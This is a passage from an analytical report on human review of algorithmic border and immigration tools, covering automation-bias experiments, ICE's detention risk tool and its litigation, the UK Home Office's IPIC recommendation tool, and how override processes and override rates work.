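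Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from one of the models or no advice. They earned more if an applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more money. The researchers warned those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lenders with the generic model got back an average of 109.8 points on a loan of 100, almost the same as lenders with no model. Following every recommendation would have brought them 119.8. In the hiring task, following every recommendation would have raised the average from 59.9 sums to 64.8.

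The gap is probably overstated. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, acknowledges that the researchers did not evaluate the models on a separate set of applicants, which can make a model look better than it is. The professionals without a model also did no better than random choice, so their experience helped them little.

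Although the professionals relied little on the model's advice, its bias still affected their decisions. Without advice, they slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and they discriminated against women with the generic model, which favoured men. The generic model also reduced Italians' chances. German professionals remained biased against Italians even with the fair model, which did not use nationality. An official can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias as well as her own.

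The professionals had little insight into any of this. They rated the two models as equally fair despite the warning, and those who said they had relied on the advice were no more likely to have followed it. A border authority will therefore learn very little by asking officers whether they defer to its software.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

The EU's AI Act warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. This is the only psychological bias the Act names, a strange choice given how often people in these experiments rejected good advice. For risk flags, which outputs officers accept may matter more than how many they accept.

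A flag can shift an officer's judgement partly because people look for confirmation. An officer who reads "overstay risk" before opening the file may see a modest bank balance as a motive for working illegally, even if she reads every page. She might have passed over the same balance in a file without a flag.

Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice that fits a stereotype and to doubt advice that doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, studied it in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the experiment found no evidence of automation bias.

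The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the prediction made no significant difference. The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and did not find this selective pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently come to light, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness could fade as people forget the scandal. Alternatively, civil servants may be less prone to this pattern.

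*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement. This is reassuring when their judgement is sound, because they will resist bad advice, but much less so when a flag reflects a prejudice they share.

At a visa office, selective adherence could lead to unequal refusals even when the software's error rate is the same for each group. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 applicants from a country that officers trust and 100 from a country they don't. If officers clear 70 of the first group and 40 of the second, they wrongly refuse 30 people from the first country and 60 from the second. The disparity comes from the officers, who sign every refusal. An audit of the software alone would miss it, because the software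 made the same number of mistakes about each group.

### From volunteers to border officers

None of these experiments tested border guards at work. The participants in the face-matching studies were mostly students and volunteers. They looked at photographs on paper or on a screen, faced no queue and risked nothing by being wrong. An officer, by contrast, can ask travellers to take off their glasses or say where they were born. The effects will not be the same size at a border, so an authority would have to measure them with its own staff and software.

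The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, because experience doesn't seem to prevent them. Kokje and colleagues note error rates of 10% to 20% in face matching under ideal conditions, even among people who do it for a living. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, including among experienced radiologists.

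Long experience with an accurate system may make reviewers worse at catching its errors. In a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, summarised by Kokje and colleagues, participants completed a round in which every computer answer was right and received feedback on their own performance. Afterwards they relied on the computer more and made more errors when it was wrong. A guard at an airport gate can see months of correct matches, so she may come to trust the system more than laboratory volunteers do.

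Impostors are also much rarer at a real border than in laboratory tests, where usually half the pairs are mismatches. In the second experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 78 participants judged blocks in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Rarity did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but it made them more likely to answer "match". The 5% block contained only two mismatched pairs, too few to show reliably how often people miss a rare impostor. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, also used a 10% mismatch rate and found the same tendency, especially when the software showed participants a plain "match" or "mismatch".

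Howard and colleagues expect the opposite problem when a gate rejects someone. Most failed matches probably have an innocent cause, such as a poor image, so officers may get used to dismissing them and letting people through. The same officer could then trust the system too much when it reports a match and too little when it reports a mismatch, and both habits help an impostor.

Risk flags differ more from the conditions in the Joint Research Centre's study. The hiring professionals in the study had to guess how many sums a stranger could do, while a visa officer has documents and knows the kind of case. The officer may also fear the consequences of clearing someone who later commits a crime. Nobody in the study faced that pressure, which could make officers follow a warning far more often than 55% of the time.

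### Scores and explanations

The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence level and a clear rationale for their output. The experimental support for both measures is weak, though they seem sensible.

In the experiments by Kokje and colleagues, the network measured the distance between two faces and classified any pair with a distance above 0.40 as a mismatch. Distances of 0.39 and 0.41 therefore produced opposite results, and an officer who sees only the result cannot tell that both were close to the threshold.

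In their third experiment, 75 participants judged pairs with either the verdict alone or the verdict and a similarity rating. The rating improved overall performance marginally and made people more certain of their decisions, but it did not help them reject wrong answers. Greater certainty without better detection of errors is a problem at a border. Mueller replaced the verdict with the rating, which made answers less biased but no more accurate. An authority that wants to show a rating should probably leave out the verdict.

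Telling people the system's accuracy had little effect. In the first experiment, participants read that the network was 95% accurate, that it was 70% accurate, or that its accuracy was unknown. The network was the same in all three conditions, and participants' performance did not differ significantly between them. This counts against the idea that giving officers an error rate will make them more careful. But the participants saw a figure for the whole system, and the experiment did not test what happens when people learn that only 8% of hits of a particular kind are correct.

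The evidence that explanations improve reviewers' judgement is also weak. The Joint Research Centre's professionals saw a grade for each characteristic of each applicant, so they could tell exactly why the model preferred one of them, but they still chose no better than professionals without a model. Since everyone who got advice also got the explanation, the study can't separate the effects of the two. Selten and colleagues did vary the explanations and found no effect on police officers' trust. Green reports a worse result, in which explanations increased trust in bad recommendations.

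The kind of explanation an officer sees probably affects her judgement. She can compare an Austrian alert with the passport in front of her, which may prove the hit wrong. A list of weights shows why the software reached its result but gives her nothing to check that result against, and it may make a bad result look well reasoned. Border systems should therefore show the underlying record first and explain the software's result only when the officer asks.

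In *AI-augmented decision-making in one-to-one face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and Gaube let participants request advice and explanations. Their overall performance did not differ significantly from that of participants who saw them automatically. Participants who asked for advice tended to agree with it, while those who asked for explanations tended to disagree with the advice. The explanations may have exposed weaknesses in the advice, or participants may have asked for them when they already had doubts.

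### Warnings and training

A warning is the cheapest kind of training, but it does not work well. Fysh and Bindemann told some participants to ignore the computer's answers, but the answers still influenced them. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) likewise cites research in which wrong labels reduced people's precision even after a warning that the machine could be wrong. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the warning about discrimination did not make professionals less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one.

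On this evidence, reviewers would still have automation bias after reading a page about it in the manual. A developer might try to satisfy the AI Act's requirement on automation bias with such a page.

Proper training may do more, though Green found that it leaves some of the bias in place. Howard and colleagues think that forensic examiners who understand how an algorithm works may learn to use its output well. But examiners have weeks or months for a comparison and border guards have only seconds, so a course for guards would have to make a few specific errors easy to recognise, such as the software's tendency to confuse people of the same sex, age and race.

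Officers also need to find out when they were wrong. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no feedback on their decisions or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. But people can learn to stop checking when they get feedback from a system that is nearly always right, as they did in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment. The feedback has to include cases in which the software failed, and an authority may have to plant these.

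Reviewers could also work in pairs. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs of people matched faces better than individuals, but a pair did no better than its more accurate member or fell short of what two independent judgements should achieve.

### Judging before seeing the output

The most promising remedy is to ask for the officer's own answer first. In the second of their on-request experiments, Kokje and colleagues had participants judge a pair of faces unaided and showed them the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. Participants and the AI together did better than the AI alone, which the researchers had not achieved before. Participants agreed with the AI less often and were more confident when they rejected incorrect advice. This single laboratory result is a good reason to run a trial at some border desks, but not enough to redesign all of them.

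As a rough calculation, suppose the software gets 93% of comparisons right, the officer gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 comparisons, they disagree 242 times. The software is right in 186 of these cases and the officer in 56. If she always defers to the software, the team is 93% accurate, and if she never does, it is 80% accurate. For the team to be more accurate than the software, she has to overrule it in more of the 56 cases where she is right than of the 186 where she is wrong.

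They also make the same mistake 14 times, and in those cases no conflict appears on the screen to alert anyone. The real number would probably be higher because, as Howard and colleagues warn, similar facial features may mislead both people and algorithms.

Asking an officer for her judgement first is harder with risk flags. If she receives only flagged applications, she knows each one is flagged even if the screen hides it. The authority would have to mix in unflagged applications, as the Dutch regulator's draft suggests, and let her assess each one before revealing which were flagged. With a name match, she can judge little without seeing the alert, because her task is to compare it with the applicant. She should therefore see both records from the start, but no estimate of how likely the match is.

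The software must also lock and store the first answer. Otherwise a hurried officer will click anything to reach the output and then change her answer to agree with it. With both answers on file, the authority can count how often she changed her answer after seeing the output and, when the correct answer later becomes known, check whether the new answer was more accurate.

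## Authority to disagree with the software

Suppose an officer has read the whole file, judged it before seeing the software's output, and concluded that the software is wrong. Border agencies usually give her formal permission to say so, but whether she does depends on how much authority she has and what happens to her if she is mistaken.

### Cases, rules and the off switch

Human control of a border system can mean the power to change the decision in one case, to suspend the whole system, or to change its rules. Agencies tend to split these powers between people who rarely meet. The official handling a file can decide against the software's output, sometimes only with a supervisor's agreement. Staff at headquarters set the scores, thresholds and risk indicators. The power to suspend the system is often the hardest to locate, and the EU's AI Act doesn't specify who within an organisation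 should hold it.

In ETIAS, a National Unit officer may notice that an indicator keeps flagging nurses for no good reason. She can approve each nurse's application, but the indicator will still flag the next one. The Central Unit can delete the indicator, but it doesn't decide the cases in which the fault shows up.

Some separation between applying an indicator and changing it is sensible, because an officer who could rewrite one alone could also use it to target a nationality she dislikes. But the people who see the errors need a quick way to reach the people who can correct the rule, and most descriptions of human review omit it.

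### What disagreement costs the officer

Even the power to change a single case can be empty, because the officer's own risks are lopsided.

| | The person is harmless | The person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Officer follows the flag | Usually no cost to her, since the person can seldom prove the mistake | No cost to her |
| Officer clears the person | Some extra work to explain the decision | An inquiry, with her name on the file |

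If she cared only about her own costs, she would clear someone when:

p × H + E < (1 − p) × W

Here p is the probability that the person will cause harm, and H is what the officer suffers if she clears someone who then causes harm. W is what she suffers for refusing a harmless person, and E is the effort of writing up her disagreement.

Suppose a border officer would face 1,000 hours of trouble from an inquiry if she cleared a dangerous person, and an average of one hour if she wrongly refused someone. Overriding the software also takes half an hour to write up. If one flagged person in 100 is dangerous, clearing someone means 10.5 hours of trouble for her on average, and following the flag means about one. To avoid trouble, she would follow the flag even though it is wrong 99 times in 100. On these invented figures, clearing people is less trouble for her only when the chance of danger is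 below about one in 2,000.

Real officers don't calculate like this, and many care about the applicant, but the comparison still explains why reminding them of their discretion may change very little. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the handbook for Polish employment advisers told them that the system recorded any change they made. A trainer warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The advisers rarely departed from the algorithm.

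The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such people a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The EDPS quotes her on the Air France crash, where the crew had to take over at the last minute in an emergency, which people do badly.

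Following the software therefore carries some risk for an officer too. The Detroit investigators who made an arrest based on a false face match took the blame for it. But that arrest became public, and wrongful visa refusals rarely make the news.

### How the US detention tool scored people

The Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) shows what happens when the three powers conflict. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced it in 2012 to recommend whether to detain or release people the agency had arrested. Evans and Koulish (2020) published the RCA's scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* after requests and litigation that took more than six years.

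An ICE officer interviewed the person, and the software combined the answers with database records. It produced one score for danger to the public, based mostly on criminal history, and another for the risk of flight. In the first version, 0 to 4 points meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium and 12 or more high. Ties to the community reduced the flight-risk score, which had to reach −5 to count as low.

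A man who lived with his family (−1), had been at the same address for six months (−1), had a child with US citizenship (−2) and had a lawyer (−1) scored −5. Without the lawyer, he would have been a medium flight risk. The tool recommended release only for people who scored low on both scales. For other combinations, it either recommended detention or made no recommendation and left the decision to a supervisor. Separate rules covered people subject to mandatory detention.

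The officer recorded whether she agreed and gave reasons if she didn't. A supervisor then made the final decision. Headquarters controlled the points, the thresholds and the recommendation attached to each combination.

The software could also remove the officer's choice by mistake. Evans and Koulish found that its rules wrongly classed some people with removal charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention. These people then received paperwork stating that they had no right to a review by an immigration judge. The scope of mandatory detention remains contested. *Petitioner's Reply* (2025), a brief in a Californian case, argues that ICE applied a mandatory detention provision to a woman it had lawfully released.

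### Who departed from the tool, and in which direction

By February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of the recommendations. Evans and Koulish report figures from about a month after the national rollout. A bond is a payment that lets someone leave detention while their case continues.

| Outcome | Recommended by the tool | Decided by supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Detention without bond | 47% | 76% |
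| Detention with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Left to the supervisor | 20% | Not applicable |

Supervisors released more people than the tool recommended for release, partly because it had left a fifth of the decisions to them. But their main effect was to deny bond, partly because of local practice. Some field offices automatically detained anyone arrested for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000.

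*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) examined 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. In one early version of the software, officers disagreed with 32.6% of low danger ratings and 17.8% of high ones. In a later version, they disagreed with 20.3% of low ratings but only 1.7% of high ones. They also disagreed more with low danger ratings than with low flight-risk ratings. Koulish and Calvo suggest that releasing someone who commits a crime carries a greater professional risk than releasing someone who disappears. That fits the comparison of personal consequences, though the data can't separate fear of blame from a sincere preference for detention.

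### Headquarters changes the recommendations

ICE responded to the disagreement by changing the tool. In January 2014, headquarters announced new scores to bring it closer to the "actual Detain/Release decisions" of its users, and expected fewer overrides. A conviction for drug possession in the previous five years went from 2 points to 4, while the highest score that counted as low danger fell from 4 to 3. The same person could move from low to medium danger without doing anything new. Evans and Koulish found that the change rested on supervisors' decisions, with no evidence that people rated low risk had gone on to commit crimes.

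The revision also helped some people by giving more weight to family ties and recommending release for those rated low danger and medium flight risk. In February 2015, ICE tied the scores to the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 added 14 flight-risk points, enough on its own for a high rating. The tool also stopped recommending bond.

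On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. It also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) points out that an officer who wanted to release someone then had to override the recommendation manually.

Because the change was sudden, Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, could measure its effect by comparing decisions before and after it, reasoning that the people ICE arrested did not change overnight. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%, although officers' formal discretion had not changed.

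Before the change, officers rejected well over half of recommendations to release but almost none to detain. Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges have been so unwilling to reject recommendations to detain, and suggests that ICE officers lack judges' independence. After the change, officers rejected recommendations to detain slightly more often, but supervisors responded by overruling more of their decisions to release, so the extra layer of human review made it harder to disagree with the software.

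Hausman cannot separate the effect of removing the recommendation from the effect of changing the flight-risk scores, because ICE did both at the same time. Either way, headquarters halved releases by editing software, without taking away anyone's written authority.

### What the courts did

In February 2020, the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued ICE's New York field office in *Velesaca v. Decker*. They alleged that it had secretly stopped releasing people in mid-2017. Hausman, then a doctoral candidate, analysed ICE's data for them. Judge Alvin Hellerstein's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) sets out Hausman's figures.

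From January 2013 to 5 June 2017, the office released people in 2,227 of 13,532 cases (16%). From then until September 2019, it released people in 109 of 6,788 (1.6%). Among people the tool rated low risk for both flight and danger, the office released 348 of 874 and set bond for 61 in the first period (47% combined), but released nine of 322 and set bond for three in the second (3.7% combined). Summaries of the complaint put the later figure at 2% or 3%, so the counts are more reliable.

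ICE replied that no such policy existed and that its officers considered each person individually. Of its 2,477 New York arrests in the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 involved someone with a conviction or pending criminal charges. That could explain a low overall release rate, but it doesn't explain well why the rate collapsed among people whom ICE's own software still rated as low risk.

Judge Hellerstein found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, ICE accepted that such a policy would conflict with immigration law, at least without a formal rule-making process. On 31 March 2020, he ordered the office to return to individual decisions, and he later gave it until 5 June to reassess people already in detention. ICE appealed and then withdrew the appeal.

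This was a preliminary ruling on how an office used its discretion, and it left open whether the RCA itself was lawful. Hellerstein's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) bound the New York director and his successors, but not ICE's other field offices. The dispute in New York continued, and in December 2020 the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce the injunction, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. Nguyen reports in the *Davis Vanguard*, a local news site, that the court later approved a settlement securing a fair release assessment for the people affected.

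The court was in effect exercising stop authority from outside, almost three years after ICE changed the software.

### The case against free discretion

Giving officers more freedom would not obviously have helped. ICE supervisors had plenty, and many used it to detain people the tool had rated low risk.

Officials with wide discretion also disagree with one another far more than the facts can justify. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared US asylum decisions within the same offices and courts. A Colombian applicant in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional asylum office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer. Reasonable disagreement over close cases may explain some of this variation, but it is unlikely that enough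 cases were close to explain all of it.

Politics may also affect officers' decisions, though it should not affect a detainee's chances. Koulish and Calvo found that officers' disagreement with one version of the RCA rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although the algorithm had not changed. On 26 September, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Disagreement with low danger ratings, which averaged 26% over the surrounding six weeks, reached 43.5% the next day and 53.1% the day after. Two days of data are weak evidence, and their statistical model estimated a smaller effect of 4.6 percentage points on the gap between low-risk and high-risk cases.

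Chugh (2022) argues that risk tools can improve due process for detainees, even though scholars have heavily criticised ICE's tool, the RCA. A published score applies the same weights to everyone, and a lawyer can point to a specific error in it. *Risk Assessment and Immigration Court* (2023) also describes a chance to overcome human bias, along with a danger that the tools will worsen racial disparities while appearing objective. The RCA did little to improve due process because ICE kept its results from detainees, their lawyers and immigration judges.

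### When to limit discretion

Discretion is bounded when an official may depart from the output only on listed grounds, within a set range or with someone's approval. That works best when the relevant facts are few and easy to check. An officer should not be able to dismiss a fingerprint match just because the traveller seems honest, but she should be able to reject it if a new set of prints doesn't match.

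Free discretion is more useful when nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. A woman with little money and no permanent job may still have a good reason to visit for a week and return home. If officers may clear her only on the basis of savings or employment, they will repeat the software's mistake. They need to be free to use other evidence, but should have to say what it was.

The limits on overriding the software can also depend on whether the override favors the applicant. From February 2015, an ICE supervisor who wanted to detain someone solely for abusing a visa needed the field office director's approval, so the extra step applied to the decision that took away someone's liberty. Similarly, a visa authority could let one officer clear a risk-indicator flag by giving written reasons, but require a second person's agreement before she refuses an applicant the software passed. Clearing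 a specific security alert should also require a second person's agreement, because a mistake could lead to deaths.

Limits on officers' authority to override a tool are only as good as the tool's rules. After June 2017, an ICE officer who always followed the RCA would have detained more than nine in ten people. Before an agency tightly restricts overrides, it should have evidence that the tool's scores predict what they are supposed to predict. Evans and Koulish asked ICE for such evidence and received none.

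### What an authority requirement should specify

The agency should put the official's power to depart from the software's output in writing and attach it to a named post. The document should state which outputs she can change, what evidence she can use, and which results the law fixes regardless of her view. If a Schengen alert obliges her to refuse, the agency shouldn't describe her signature as a review of the risk. She also needs a way to challenge the classification when the software wrongly treats a result as mandatory. A supervisor who reverses her decision should have to give reasons, whether the new decision is to approve or refuse.

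The same document should cover changes to the rules. Each new score or threshold needs a date, a responsible official and an estimate of how many outcomes it will change. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such policy changes transparently. An agency may have grounds to keep some indicators secret, but it could still show the change to an outside oversight body before using it. In *Political accountability at the digital border* (2023), Singler argues that the harms of border technology are usually foreseen, even if unintended, so its developers should remain accountable.

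Protection from reprisal has to cover honest mistakes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that reviewers should not be punished for them, though the organisation must still be able to assess their work. A border agency can judge a decision by the evidence available at the time and reserve discipline for dishonesty or gross neglect. Promotion panels and performance targets should follow the same rule, because an officer can suffer for a decision without any formal punishment. It would also help to look for wrongful refusals as hard as for harmful clearances, because otherwise an officer's safest choice is still to follow the software's flag.

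The authority to stop the software needs a named holder and a deputy for nights and weekends. The holder should not be the manager whose targets depend on throughput, or the person who wrote the rule. Any reviewer should be able to request a suspension and get a written answer within a fixed time. Numerical triggers would also help. For instance, if reviewers clear 95 of the last 100 people flagged by one indicator, the holder would have to suspend it or explain why not. The holder should be able to switch off that indicator and leave the checks for stolen passports running, since a power that can only close the whole border will hardly ever be used. The plan also has to specify how staff will handle cases during a suspension and who can approve a restart.

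For the most serious decisions, including identifications of the kind covered by the AI Act's two-person rule, a second reviewer should reach a conclusion from the same evidence before learning the first reviewer's answer. A countersignature is a much weaker check, especially when the supervisor has already read the software's recommendation and the officer's comments, as happens at ICE.

Suppose each reviewer upholds 30% of wrong flags and mistakenly clears 10% of correct ones, and their errors are independent.

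| Arrangement | Wrong flags upheld | Correct flags cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| A second official always countersigns | 30% | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can clear | 9% | 19% |
| Two independent reviewers, with a third settling disagreements | 21.6% | 2.8% |

Letting either reviewer clear the person protects travellers best but nearly doubles the number of correct flags that reviewers dismiss. Adding a third reviewer reduces both kinds of error. In practice the gain would be smaller, because all three can make the same mistake when a file is misleading. The agency would also need the third reviewer for 42% of the wrong flags and 18% of the correct ones, so it would have to reserve this arrangement for detention and other decisions that are hard to undo.

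## How an override works and what its rate shows

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the software's output and affects the case. An officer with the authority to override also needs software that carries out her decision. After she clicks "reject", the case has to change, somebody has to correct the faulty data in every database that holds it, and the people who maintain the rules have to learn of the error. If the process stops at the click, the traveller may get through today but set off the same flag on the next trip.

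### From the rejected flag to the corrected rule

In the earlier example, the EES failed to record a traveller's exit in April. Once ETIAS is running, she applies for an authorisation, and her supposed overstay produces a hit. She sends payslips showing she was back at work in May, and the officer concludes the hit is wrong.

The officer can reject the hit only if the software allows it. The software may treat the result as mandatory, as ICE's detention tool wrongly did for some people, or give her only two options, confirming the hit or sending the file to a supervisor.

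She then has to give a reason. "Not a risk" is enough to close the file, but a specific reason such as "April exit missing, May payslips seen" also shows the next officer what happened and lets an analyst count how many other hits come from missing exits.

An override also has to change the case itself. Reviewers often work in one program while the case is stored in another, so an override recorded in the first may have no effect until somebody enters it in the second.

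Even if all this works and the traveller gets her authorisation, the false overstay remains in the EES. The officer's access is read-only, so the officer probably can't correct the entry. The officer has to ask the authority that holds it, perhaps in another country, which takes time from other cases.

Forti (2024), in *Addressing Algorithmic Errors in Data-Driven Border Control Procedures*, attributes the poor quality of data in EU border databases to causes including spelling errors, mistakes in converting names to the Latin alphabet, misleading birth certificates, technical failures and a lack of training. Forti also warns that wrong outputs can become later inputs. If an earlier officer had refused this traveller because of the false overstay, correcting the EES would not remove the refusal from ETIAS.

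A correction can also cause new errors. In a letter about the UK's eVisa, the online record of a person's immigration status, Open Rights Group (2025) describes mismatches between the names in some passports' machine-readable strips and the names in UK systems. In March 2025, many users were locked out of their accounts or saw incorrect information. The Home Office later confirmed that a patch meant to fix a bug had caused this. After any correction, somebody should therefore check what the next officer will see.

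Finally, whoever maintains the rules has to learn of the error. This should be fairly easy with airline bookings, because the national passenger information unit that screens passengers also creates new screening criteria, as *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* explains. In ETIAS, the Central Unit will depend on reports from officers in many countries.

The people who write the rules probably hear about successful hits more reliably than mistaken ones. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the EU's passenger data rules, describes a passenger who arrived with 4 kg of heroin and matched criteria that analysts had created after the arrests of other smugglers. Analysts could learn as much about a bad criterion from a hundred rejected matches, but these, unlike arrests, go unnoticed unless somebody counts them.

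### Flagged again on the next trip

Unlike the traveller with the missing exit, the nurse from Leeds was flagged because of an accurate record. The Austrian alert matches her name and birth date but concerns another woman. Her application can proceed once the Central Unit deletes the false hit, but her next application will match the alert again.

Preventing a repeat flag requires a different repair for each kind of error:

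| What was wrong | What prevents the next flag | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| The record is false | Correcting it, along with any copies and later decisions that relied on it | The authority that holds the record |
| The record is true but concerns someone else | A lasting note that these are two different people | The office that runs the match |
| The traveller fits a risk indicator but poses no risk | A narrower indicator, or a clearance that carries over to later trips | The office that writes the indicators |

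The officer who grants the override often can't make any of these repairs. The override protects the traveller only that one time unless the software sends her finding to the office that can make them.

Repeated review is risky even when each reviewer is careful. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold 5% of false flags, and a traveller gets the same false flag on ten trips. If the reviews are independent, her chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

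The EU's PNR Directive addresses part of this problem. Article 12 lets a passenger information unit keep a negative result for as long as it holds the underlying booking data, to avoid future false matches. This is useful, but units don't have to do it. It also reduces privacy, because the state keeps data about someone after finding no reason to suspect her. That loss of privacy seems acceptable if the unit stores only what it needs to tell two people apart.

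A stored clearance should apply only to the hit that the officer reviewed. The authority should tie it to a passport or fingerprints, so that the woman in the alert can't use the nurse's clearance. If the alert changes, the authority should review the match again. A clearance should expire sooner if the hit came from a risk indicator than if it came from a name match, because a traveller's circumstances can change but she will still not be the person in the alert.

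### Accepting and rejecting in a Home Office tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. It applies rules to immigration records and recommends which cases staff should consider for a particular action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests.

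Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that the system's design pushes officials towards accepting its recommendations. Officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection. The group asks what would stop officials who face backlogs and targets from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide from that November, mostly supports the point about explanations, but in a weaker form. A caseworker opens a recommended case and accepts it, rejects it or places it on hold. To accept, she clicks to confirm. To reject, she must tick at least one reason from a list, and she has to write an explanation only if her reason is not on the list. The form also has a details box marked as optional, though the guide calls filling it in "desirable". Placing a case on hold works in much the same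 way as rejecting it.

Rejecting a recommendation always takes a reason, but not always a written one. The difference in effort could still matter. If choosing and explaining a reason takes 50 seconds, a caseworker who rejects half of 100 recommendations spends about 42 minutes more on the form than a colleague who accepts them all. But accepting a recommendation can create work later, because the caseworker then has to book the action in Atlas, a separate case management system. I would want both tasks timed before calling acceptance easier overall.

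The time limits on changes are harder to interpret, because an accepted case may simply move to the next stage sooner. Even so, a caseworker who accepts too quickly has less time to notice and undo her mistake.

The guide also shows how an override could be recorded in one system but not another. Before deciding, caseworkers must check the person's record in the case management systems as well as in IPIC, and they must enter any updates there separately. When they reject a case, they click to confirm that they have made those updates. Someone in a hurry could click without updating anything, and the next official to open the record would not see the reason for the rejection.

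Another weakness is that the list of recommended cases shows each person's gender and nationality before the caseworker opens the file. Given the evidence that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, it would be better to show these details later, when they matter to the action.

The Home Office denies that IPIC makes decisions. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a request for IPIC documents, the department said that the tool only makes recommendations and that staff "are encouraged to reject" unsuitable ones. It also said that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, that an accepted recommendation has no effect until a member of staff enters it in the case system, and that the department checks a random sample of data from the tool's features and rules each year.

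The absence of targets counts in the Home Office's favour, and the separate entry in Atlas gives staff a second chance to stop. But encouragement in a manual doesn't remove the extra step, and a caseworker who has just accepted a case without reading it will probably book the action without reading it too. The yearly check, as the Home Office describes it, covers data and rules, so it might not reveal that caseworkers had accepted bad recommendations. A rule that started to go wrong in February could also run for months before anyone sampled it.

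The two sides also disagree about what the tool is for. Privacy International says that training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives EU citizens a right to stay in the UK. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and only suggests which case to progress. The ICO accepted this and the statement that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. But it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold information, and did not examine how caseworkers use the tool.

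The dispute then moved to data protection law. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) announced a complaint filed with the same regulator on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which is used to review electronic monitoring. The legal submission is 94 pages long, according to Computer Weekly.

The simplest improvement would be to ask caseworkers for a reason when they accept a recommended action as well as when they reject one. A caseworker who accepts could tick the evidence that supports the action, which would take a few seconds and give an auditor something to check. Dropping the reason for rejections would make the two choices equally quick, but analysts would lose the information they need to repair the rules.

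The Home Office could also publish how often caseworkers reject IPIC's recommendations, since the tool already displays the number of accepted, rejected and held cases. The Home Office told the ICO that each rule applies to "the widest possible pool of records", which managers can then narrow. If they don't narrow it much, a good caseworker should reject many of the recommendations.

### How often a careful reviewer should say no

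The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers depart from. Nobody can tell whether a rate is too low without knowing how often the software is wrong.

Suppose software screens one million travellers, including 100 people the authority is looking for. It flags 90% of those 100 and mistakenly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People the authority wants (100) | 90 | 10 |
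| Everyone else (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Reviewers receive 10,089 flags, of which 9,999 are wrong. A reviewer who made no mistakes would have this override rate:

wrong flags ÷ all flags = 9,999 ÷ 10,089 = 99.1%

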